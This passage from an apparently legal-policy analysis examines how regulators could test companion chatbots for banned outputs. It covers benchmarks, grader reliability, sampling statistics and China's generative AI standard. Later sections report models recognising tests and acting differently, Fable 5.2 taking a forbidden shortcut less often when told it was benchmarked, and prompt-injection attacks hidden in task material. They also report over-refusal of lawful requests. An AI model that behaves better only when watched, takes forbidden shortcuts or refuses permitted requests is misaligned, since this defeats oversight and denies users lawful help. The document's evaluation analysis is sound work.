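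*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark for companionship behavior, matches the rest of Washington's list more closely. Its 368 prompts, developed from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI, cover 31 user behaviors, such as naming the chatbot or declaring love for it. Graders look for replies that reinforce companionship by flattering the user, claiming human feelings, prolonging the conversation or presenting the AI as better than people. They also look for replies that maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting the user talk to a friend or a professional. All the models tested reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries.

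The labels still differ from the law in ways that affect the count. INTIMA's retention label includes follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needed to know, so "How did your test go?" might count. Washington restricts the narrower act of prompting a user to return for emotional support. INTIMA's sycophancy label covers validating a user's feelings without nuance, which isn't praise. A regulator could reuse many of the prompts but would have to rewrite the grading instructions for each clause.

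### Emotional dependence and studies of people

Some statutory terms can't be graded from a chatbot's replies. The Washington State Legislature listed "emotional dependency" among the dangers that justified its act, and the act restricts outputs designed to promote exclusive reliance on the chatbot "or similar forms of inappropriate emotional dependence". A grader can recognize a reply like "You don't need anyone but me", but the reply doesn't show whether the child came to believe it.

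A separate experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows what studying people adds. After a 15-minute chat with a bot named Jessie, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
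| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's summary gives the largest increase as 14 times, though the message counts imply nearly 16. More awkwardly for Washington, the clause on goodbyes leaves out the curiosity hook, which held people longest of the five tactics, and plainly covers the needy plea, which held them for the least time.

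Staying was also a poor sign of attachment. Participants' ratings suggested that they kept writing out of curiosity and anger, not guilt or enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In a later experiment with 1,160 adults, the curiosity hook worked about equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. These results are decent evidence that such lines prolong a conversation, but they don't show that anyone became dependent, and none of the participants were children.

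Dependence takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

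The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and they were mixed. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to lower dependence, so the trial gives little support to the assumption that intimate talk makes people dependent. The trial also didn't compare a chatbot that pleads when users say goodbye with one that doesn't, which is the comparison Washington would need.

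An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers expose children to weeks of deliberate manipulation, but it might let them remove the pleas from an app that already pleads with its users. Researchers could give a random half of the users a version without the pleas and compare the two groups after two months. Operators could run this experiment easily, since many companies already test product changes this way. The result would still be an average over many children, so it could help justify a ban on certain replies, but a grader couldn't use it to determine which reply broke the law.

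### How well lawyers and models apply legal text

Even when a grader can judge a term from the text, the grader must apply law to facts, and trained people do this less consistently than one might hope. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three legally trained reviewers rated how likely each system was to comply with a given article of the EU's AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which the paper describes as moderate. The reviewers gave one credit-scoring system a 1 and two 5s.

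Ten models did the same task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to the reviewers' median, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 and a difference of more than one point on only seven excerpts. Others were too lenient, such as o3 mini, which scored compliance higher than the median reviewer on 54.2% of excerpts and lower on only 1.7%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the reviewers overall.

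This is encouraging for automated grading, but the models were reading documents about AI systems, which is a different task from judging whether a chatbot sounds hurt. A median also hides disagreement. If three lawyers give ratings of 1, 5 and 5, a model that answers 5 matches the median but disagrees with one of the lawyers.

*EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on more than 4,435 questions based on Chinese and EU law. Many of the questions disguise an unlawful request, such as using applicants' previous salaries to lower their scores. GPT 5.5 scored 79.3 out of 100, compared with 72.8 for three legal experts who answered a small sample without outside help. GPT 5.4 also beat the experts, as did Claude Opus 4.8, narrowly. Most of the other models did far worse.

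EADC is closer to a law exam than to a measure of violations, because a model earns 60% of its score by mentioning required points and 40% by avoiding prohibited ones. A chatbot that refused every unlawful request without explaining why would mention none of the required points and score about 40, even though it broke no rule.

The researchers used a model to grade the answers. Its scores agreed fairly well with human scores (weighted kappa of 0.79), but the check covered only 36 answers, all written by a legal expert. It doesn't establish that the grader was equally reliable on the thousands of answers that models wrote.

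### Does agreement show that a rule is clear?

Graders can agree with each other while applying a different standard from the one in the statute. If two graders flag every reply that contains the word "lonely", and no others, their kappa is a perfect 1. But they will wrongly flag "I hope you won't be lonely tonight" and miss "Fine. Go, then."

The graders in the studies above agreed closely because they had discussed how to apply the categories. The two coders of the farewell audit were among its authors and had settled the categories together. ELEPHANT's three annotators knew the project, and they reached kappas of at least 0.63 after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements. This is good research practice, and it shows that people can learn the categories. But vagueness doctrine concerns a company that has only the statute to read. If graders agree only after studying a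 ten-page manual, the statute may be unclear even though the manual is clear.

Language models make this problem worse, because they learn from much of the same text and may share habits. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models were split in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in over 85%.

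All five models nevertheless tended toward broad readings. This is worrying for a speech law, since courts often uphold such laws by reading them narrowly. A panel of models could be unanimous and still produce a violation rate that a judge would consider much too high.

He and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce disagreement. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally helped. Rewording the rule helped more, at least when the researchers had one model apply it using 12 methods of interpretation. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the readings give the same answer and 1 when they split evenly between two. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to a ban on promoting or condoning them cut the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

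The new rule is clearer, but it also changes what is banned. A chatbot that neutrally explains how a medieval rack worked arguably breaks the original rule but not the new one. Most people who reviewed the selected rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that such changes are easy to miss. A state that revises its grading instructions until the graders agree could gradually replace the legislature's ban with one that is easier to grade.

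Consistency within a single grader proves even less. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that separated all the compliant texts from the non-compliant ones in a set of 15 and gave stable scores on repeated queries. But one person labeled the texts, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The system also gives its model the same short summary, drawn from three passages of a large legal collection, whatever the text is about. The model may have learned the relevant law in training, but stable scores can't show that it applied the right provision.

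Disagreement can also have more than one cause. In AIReg-Bench, one of the six reviewers was very strict and another very lenient. Agreement (alpha) rises from 0.651 to 0.786 when those two are excluded, so part of the disagreement came from the reviewers rather than the AI Act. A fact can also be hard to determine even when the rule is clear, as the Supreme Court observed in *Williams*.

A regulator can separate these explanations fairly easily. It could give one group of graders only the statute and another the full instructions, then compare their answers. The replies they grade could include some that lawyers had already classified, and pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the chatbot's name. If the first group agrees that "Please don't leave, I need you!" violates the ban but splits over "I'll miss you!", the state can reasonably enforce the ban as written against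 the first reply. It should publish a rule that settles whether the second is banned before penalizing anyone for it.

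## How much testing is enough and what a pass shows

Once graders agree on what counts as a violation, the tester has to decide how many conversations to run. Suppose a state allows companion chatbots to plead with departing children in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. Finding no pleas in 500 conversations would not be enough to show that an app complies, because an app that pleads in 0.2% of conversations, twice the limit, would pass the same test more than a third of the time.

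### Why sampling can't show "never"

A violation rate applies to a particular population of conversations, such as every conversation this month in which a minor told the app they were leaving. The tester's result applies to that population only if the test conversations are a random sample of it or imitate it well.

No number of test conversations without a violation can show that the violation rate is zero, since a slightly higher rate could have produced the same result. Ordinary software can guarantee that an app never sends a particular sentence, but not that it never sounds lonely. When a law bans what a message conveys rather than specific wording, testing can only support the claim that the violation rate is below some limit.

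If the violation rate is p, a random conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a system at the limit to pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of conversations. The inequality flips because ln(1 − p) is negative:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 0.1%, this comes to 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 clean conversations. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean conversations, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. A large image service might need a miss rate of one in 158 million under Minnesota's nudification ban. Confirming that rate would take about 470 million attempts without a success.

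If an app pleads in none of 2,995 test conversations, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it pleads in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. This means that an app at or above the 0.1% limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that an app that passes has a 95% chance of complying. If a regulator tested 100 apps that all pleaded in exactly 0.1% of conversations, about five would pass.

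### Who bears the errors

A company that complies with the law can easily fail a test that allows no failures. An app with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time (0.9995^2,995). To have a 95% chance of passing, a company needs a true rate of about 0.0017%, roughly 1/58 of the limit.

The zero-failure rule limits the risk that a bad app passes and harms children, but not the risk that a good app fails, which hurts the company and users who lose the app or get a more restricted version. That imbalance may be reasonable for sexual content sent to children, but it is harder to defend for flattery, where the state also has to worry about suppressing lawful speech.

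Using a larger sample and allowing some failures makes a good app less likely to fail by chance, without making it easier for a bad app to pass. In every row below, an app with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes about 5% of the time.

| Violations allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that an app with a true rate of 0.05% passes | True rate that gives a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
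| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 0.0017% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% | 0.025% |
| 10 | About 17,000 | 77% | 0.036% |
| 20 | About 29,100 | 94% | 0.048% |

The extra conversations cost money, especially if they are long or people have to grade them. A small company might reasonably prefer to risk the short test. But a regulator can't allow one violation and keep the sample at 2,995, because one violation in 2,995 conversations only supports the claim that the violation rate is below 0.16%.

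The outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof, and a small test favors the side that doesn't. If the state had to show, with the same confidence, that an app's violation rate exceeds 0.1%, it would need at least seven violations in 2,995 conversations. With one to six, neither the state nor the company could prove its case. An app with a violation rate of twice the limit would produce seven or more only about 39% of the time.

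A company can raise its chance of passing by repeating the test. An app with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. A rule that accepts a company's best result therefore needs to limit retests or require the company to report every one.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far, the arithmetic assumes a perfect grader. A real grader has a sensitivity, which is the share of true violations it flags, and a specificity, which is the share of lawful replies it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports mixes real violations with false alarms:

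observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI grader flags 2% of replies and has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The corrected violation rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1%, so the raw figure is nearly double the corrected one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw grades overstate rare outcomes and understate common ones. This grader overstates true rates below about 9%, which probably includes any limit a legislature would choose.

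Rare violations make the problem much worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are violations, a true rate of 0.1%. The grader catches 90 of them but also flags 999 of the 99,900 lawful replies, so about nine in ten flags are false. If a state fined the company for each flag, most of the fines would be for lawful speech.

The correction is reliable here only if the tester knows the grader's specificity very precisely. If the tester estimated specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would double to 0.2%. With an estimate of 98.9%, it would fall below zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 lawful replies labeled by people.

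Published studies use far fewer labeled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, and checked its decisions against 164 labeled pairs. Its specificity was 96.8%, based on three errors in 94 pairs, so its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 labeled answers give an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That is precise enough for a typical comparison of models but useless for testing a limit of 0.1%.

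Having people review every flagged reply is usually better. In the example above, they would read 1,089 replies instead of 100,000, and false alarms would mostly disappear. The grader would still miss a tenth of the violations, so the zero-failure test would need 3,328 conversations instead of 2,995. That increase is small only because the grader catches most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader of customer transactions that recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one case flagged nothing. If a grader caught only 20% of violations, 2,995 clean conversations would support only the claim that the violation rate is below 0.5%.

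Regulators need a labeled sample from each company's chatbot to measure a grader's accuracy, because that accuracy can vary with the chatbot being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scored graders by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. In one comparison, reusing the same accuracy figures for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. Similarly, a grader that recognizes a plea from a melodramatic companion app might miss a subtle one from a homework helper.

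### When 3,000 replies are not 3,000 trials

The zero-failure rule assumes independent conversations. If a tester collects ten replies from each of 300 conversations, the replies within a conversation share a history, and a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend in one reply is probably still playing him in the next. A standard approximation divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies per conversation and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 replies count as about 1,070 independent ones, and a test with no violations supports only the claim that the violation rate is below 0.28%. It is simpler to count each conversation once, as a violation if any reply in it breaks the ban.

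Repeated scripts cause a similar problem. A tester who runs 30 scripts 100 times each learns a lot about how the AI responds to those scripts but much less about how it responds to what children write. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance on this distinction. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the guidance, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have wider confidence intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. A ban applies to the wider population of real conversations, so a state should normally use the wider interval.

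NIST also recommends a type of statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its example, AI models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning problems, but their results on any single problem were more consistent in one set than in the other. Violations can follow the same pattern. One chatbot might plead after 1% of goodbyes of every kind, while another always pleads after one particular kind that makes up 1% of goodbyes. Both have the same violation rate, but the second company can probably fix its problem quickly. These statistical models rely on more assumptions than a simple average, and a test that finds only two or three violations gives them little data.

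Official guidance on the rest of the process is less useful here. NIST took comments on a draft about automated testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until March 31, 2026. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on that draft. The guide recommends calculating whether a test has enough items and checking automated graders against people. But it mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a behavioral ban needs both.

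### Children and other subgroups

The overall violation rate can be low even when the rate is much higher among the people the law is meant to protect. If a tenth of test conversations come from accounts that look like a minor's, a clean run of 2,995 includes about 300 of them. Those 300 support only the claim that the rate for minors is below 1%, which is ten times the limit. To support a claim of below 0.1% for minors, a state has to run 2,995 conversations from accounts that look like a minor's.

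The state might also want separate results for younger children, users in distress and Spanish speakers. Requiring an app to pass a zero-failure test for every group quickly becomes unfair as groups are added. An app with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would pass each test 74% of the time, but with ten groups it would pass all ten tests only about 5% of the time. A regulator should probably name a few important groups in advance and allow some violations in each group's test.

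### Average and worst-case prompts

A violation rate is an average over prompts. A child who uses an app every day gets many replies, so the chance of seeing at least one violation is higher than that rate. If a chatbot pleads with users to stay after one goodbye in 1,000, about 31% of children who say goodbye every night for a year will get at least one plea.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of repetition matters. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times on 18 models and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

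The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure, which required every answer to be right. Small differences between models also grew, as Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

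These tests measure ability, not compliance with a ban, and the researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the percentages don't show how often chatbots break the law. But the study is good evidence that a model can score high on single tries and still fail often over repeated use. Princeton University researchers made a similar argument in comments on NIST's draft, based on more than 500 test runs with 14 models. They wanted testers to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy.

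Hostile testing goes further and looks for the prompts that work best against a system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read during a task. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

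Average and worst-case rates are relevant to different legal questions. The average helps a regulator estimate how many ordinary children an app affects. The worst case shows whether a determined teenager can get around its safeguards, which matters if the law requires reasonable measures. Applying a limit of 0.1% to both would be a mistake, since an app that is safe in ordinary use could easily fail against experts who have spent months looking for weaknesses.

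OpenAI's tests for users under 18 cover areas including sexual content and emotional reliance, and use some of the most challenging examples from real use. The company warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such behavior typically occurs. A plaintiff who quoted a failure rate from those tests as the rate in children's everyday chats would be making that mistake.

### Counting lost lawful replies

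An app can reach a violation rate of zero by answering every message with "I can't talk about that." A test should also report the rate of wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of requests the law allows. This rate measures how much lawful speech a ban suppresses, which is useful evidence of how well the ban is tailored.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies would break a rule. One filter blocks 90 of them, along with 100 lawful replies. A stricter filter blocks 99, along with 2,000 lawful replies. The stricter filter has a much lower violation rate, but it blocks about 210 more lawful replies for each additional violation it prevents. Many people would accept that to block fake nudes of real people, but they might not accept it to block messages like "I'll miss you!"

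Developers already measure both how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 reports both rates. In September, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which would keep blocking some benign uses. Anthropic made that decision voluntarily, but if a state's penalties push a company into a similar one, a court may ask how many lawful answers users lost.

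How a test scores refusals can change the result considerably. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score on the stricter measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. A test that counted only violations would treat the same refusals as passes. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a further complication with Claude Fable 5, which handed some requests to an older model. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A regulator could also publish both sets.

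Safeguards can also remove lawful replies without causing refusals. A cautious company might make its chatbot curt whenever a child says goodbye, and the transcript would contain no refusal. A tester could detect this by running the same conversations with and without the safeguard and having graders look for friendly, lawful replies that appear only without it.

### When a pass may not carry over to real use

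Even a large and well-graded test shows only how one version of a system behaves under test conditions. If the test conversations leak, a company can train its chatbot to handle them without improving it elsewhere. Publishing the full test would help clarify a vaguely worded law, but it would also give companies this opportunity. A state could instead publish the grading rules and some sample conversations, then test chatbots on hidden ones written to the same rules. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. NIST's new testing program also keeps its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

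A model can also change after it passes, sometimes without any action by the operator. Before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An operator that licenses a model could therefore hold a certificate for a retired model. New hidden instructions can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own app improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. A sensible rule would require a new test when the model changes and at least a short one when the instructions change.

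Long conversations give a chatbot more chances to break a rule. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance with simulated users who keep talking and adapt to the model's replies, which is more realistic than sending a single prepared message. But it reports the share of the model's messages that comply. If 99.9% of messages comply and the failures are independent, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing a violation. A company that counts messages and a regulator that counts conversations could therefore report very different numbers from the same transcripts.

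Hostile users keep inventing new methods, so results against a fixed set of attacks go out of date. OpenAI notes that its older models did badly on one such set partly because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models. To test the newer model, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacking system it had not used in training. This is a better test of whether the defenses generalize, but it can't cover methods invented later.

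The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Newer models don't always say when they recognize a test. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behavior so far.

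Later evidence is somewhat more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined models' internal activity for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found this in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A regulator would need to know how much the awareness changed the model's behavior and in which direction, but the post objects that Anthropic says little about either.

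*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The paper describes this work as very tentative, and the experiment did not involve companion chatbots. But if a chatbot's pleas fell by the same proportion during testing, an app that pleaded in 0.4% of real conversations would plead in about 0.08% of test conversations, just under the limit.

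A larger sample doesn't help with this, because it only measures the model's behavior in tests more precisely. In one test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked planted services that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI warns that zero observed attacks do not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

The best check is probably a random sample of real conversations, although testers can make their own more realistic. A random sample reflects the current model, real users and long relationships, and the model has less reason to treat a conversation as a test. NIST researchers also see a growing need to monitor systems after release, according to the abstract of their March 2026 report. The regulator or an independent auditor should choose the sample, because a company could leave out its worst conversations. The drawbacks are that children will already have read any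 harmful replies, and that strangers would have to read some of the children's private conversations to find them.

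## Governments that already set standards for outputs

China has had pass rates for chatbots' answers since 2024, an example for legislatures that want a numerical limit on bad outputs. The European Union bans manipulation and nudification by AI but sets no limit that a tester could check. The US government restricts only the language models it buys and mostly asks vendors for documents.

| | China's generative AI standard | EU ban on manipulation | EU ban on nudification | US procurement rules |
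|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | 31 kinds of risky content | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Realistic intimate images made without consent | Ideological bias in models sold to the government |
| Test method | Question banks and minimum samples | None in the act | None in the act | None, though agencies can ask for a vendor's own evaluations |
| Pass mark | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | None | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | None |
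| Who judges | The company or an assessor it hires, then the regulator | Regulators and courts | Regulators and courts | The agency that buys the model |

### How China turned banned content into a test

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They forbid services to generate content that incites subversion, harms the country's image, promotes terrorism or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information, among other things. These phrases are at least as vague as "excessive praise", and the measures set no threshold for how many bad answers are too many. But they require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion, and that assessment needed a standard for passing. A technical document from early 2024 supplied it, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

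TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) developed it into a national standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test themselves.

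Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including separatism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation or using someone's likeness without permission. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. Four of the 31 are catch-alls like "other types of discriminatory content". Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the list in an earlier draft largely matched China's existing rules for online content.

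To run the test, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports. It includes at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The company updates the bank monthly. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people grade the model's answers, then repeats the process with software grading. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks.

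A model could pass this test by refusing every question, so the standard adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse the questions in one bank and answer those in the other, which covers sensitive subjects including China's political system, ethnicity, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Limit | Failures allowed in that sample |
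|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, graded by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 160 |
| Answers, graded by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 100 |
| Answers, graded by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

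### What a 90% pass rate permits

The Chinese standard's allowance of 100 bad answers in 1,000 is a hundred times the 0.1% limit used as an example for companion chatbots, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Chinese questions target the 31 risks, so a model that fails 10% of them will presumably fail a much smaller share of ordinary requests. The standard also defines model output as what the model writes before any further processing. Companies must then monitor what users type and can filter the answers, so users may never see some of the failures.

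The bigger weakness is that all the risks share one pass mark. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography. A model that failed all 150 and no others would fail about 75 in a sample of 1,000 and pass comfortably. The bank needs only 20 questions on danger to someone's physical or mental health, the risk closest to the worries behind American companion laws. About ten of them would appear in the sample, so a model could fail them all and use up only a tenth of the failures allowed.

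The pass mark also doesn't account for sampling error. If the questions were a random sample from a much larger population, a model with exactly 100 failures could have a true failure rate of nearly 12%. For 95% confidence that the true rate was below 10%, the model could have no more than about 84 failures.

### What the assessor decides

The company controls much of what goes into these seemingly objective numbers. Under TC260's 2024 document, a company may assess itself or hire someone else to do it. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality sign the report. The company writes its own questions and the rules for deciding whether an answer contains one of the 31 risks. Companies might therefore disagree about whether a question about slow economic growth risks harming the national image or is only about economics.

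The output test doesn't specify how many times to ask each question or how long the conversation should be, and it doesn't require a check on whether graders agree. A model that gives a forbidden answer one time in five will usually pass a question that the tester asks only once.

The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, without clearly requiring different questions for the final assessment. Monthly updates to the bank make the test harder to memorize, but they help less when the same company writes the new questions and trains the model.

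The numbers are also less binding than they look. The "T" in the standard's official number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, though a company that needs the regulator's approval has a strong reason to follow it. The 90% pass rate is in the main text, but the two limits on refusals are now only in an appendix labeled "for Reference", as is the list of risks. The 2024 document told companies to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 version replaces those figures with "many times" and an unspecified daily total.

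*Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated both documents, raises doubts about how closely companies will follow such standards while they are rushing out new models. It also reports that China's standards body now often delays publishing its standards. A company can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, so these delays reduce the benefit of having numbers in the standards.

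### How Chinese models answer political questions

In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, asked Chinese and American models 145 politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate.

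Those refusal rates are six or seven times the 5% limit, but they don't prove that the companies broke the rule. The limit applies only to questions a company puts in its must-answer bank, and the company can put awkward ones in the other bank. The main text requires refusal only for questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously try to elicit illegal content. Most people wouldn't think a question about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square fits either description, but a cautious Chinese company probably wouldn't put it in the must-answer bank.

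A model can also answer a question and still mislead. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Such an answer passes the must-answer test, and an assessor who accepts the official narrative would also mark it as clean. The pass rate measures agreement with the assessor's rules, so its usefulness depends on the quality of those rules.

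### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China followed up in 2026 with rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and offer emotional companionship. Parts of the draft, which the internet regulator published in December 2025, resemble an American law on companion chatbots. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health. It also required companion services to provide an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing certain words.

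The rule on exits is easier to test than Washington State's clause on goodbyes, because a tester only has to check whether the service stopped, not judge whether the chatbot sounded lonely. The rule would miss a plea made before the user gives the required command, but it would give a child a reliable way to end the conversation.

The draft set no pass rate for emotional manipulation. Its numerical thresholds were for other requirements: a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The government does set a percentage for separatist content, so it apparently found emotional manipulation harder to measure, or perhaps less urgent.

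### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. An authority must establish that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must have made a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

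A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old how lonely the night will be might meet every element of the ban except significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues found that a needy plea kept adults chatting about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. That is some evidence of distorted behavior, but hardly of significant harm. An authority would have a better case if the chatbot did this every night and the child stopped sleeping, but it would then need evidence about that child or many children like her.

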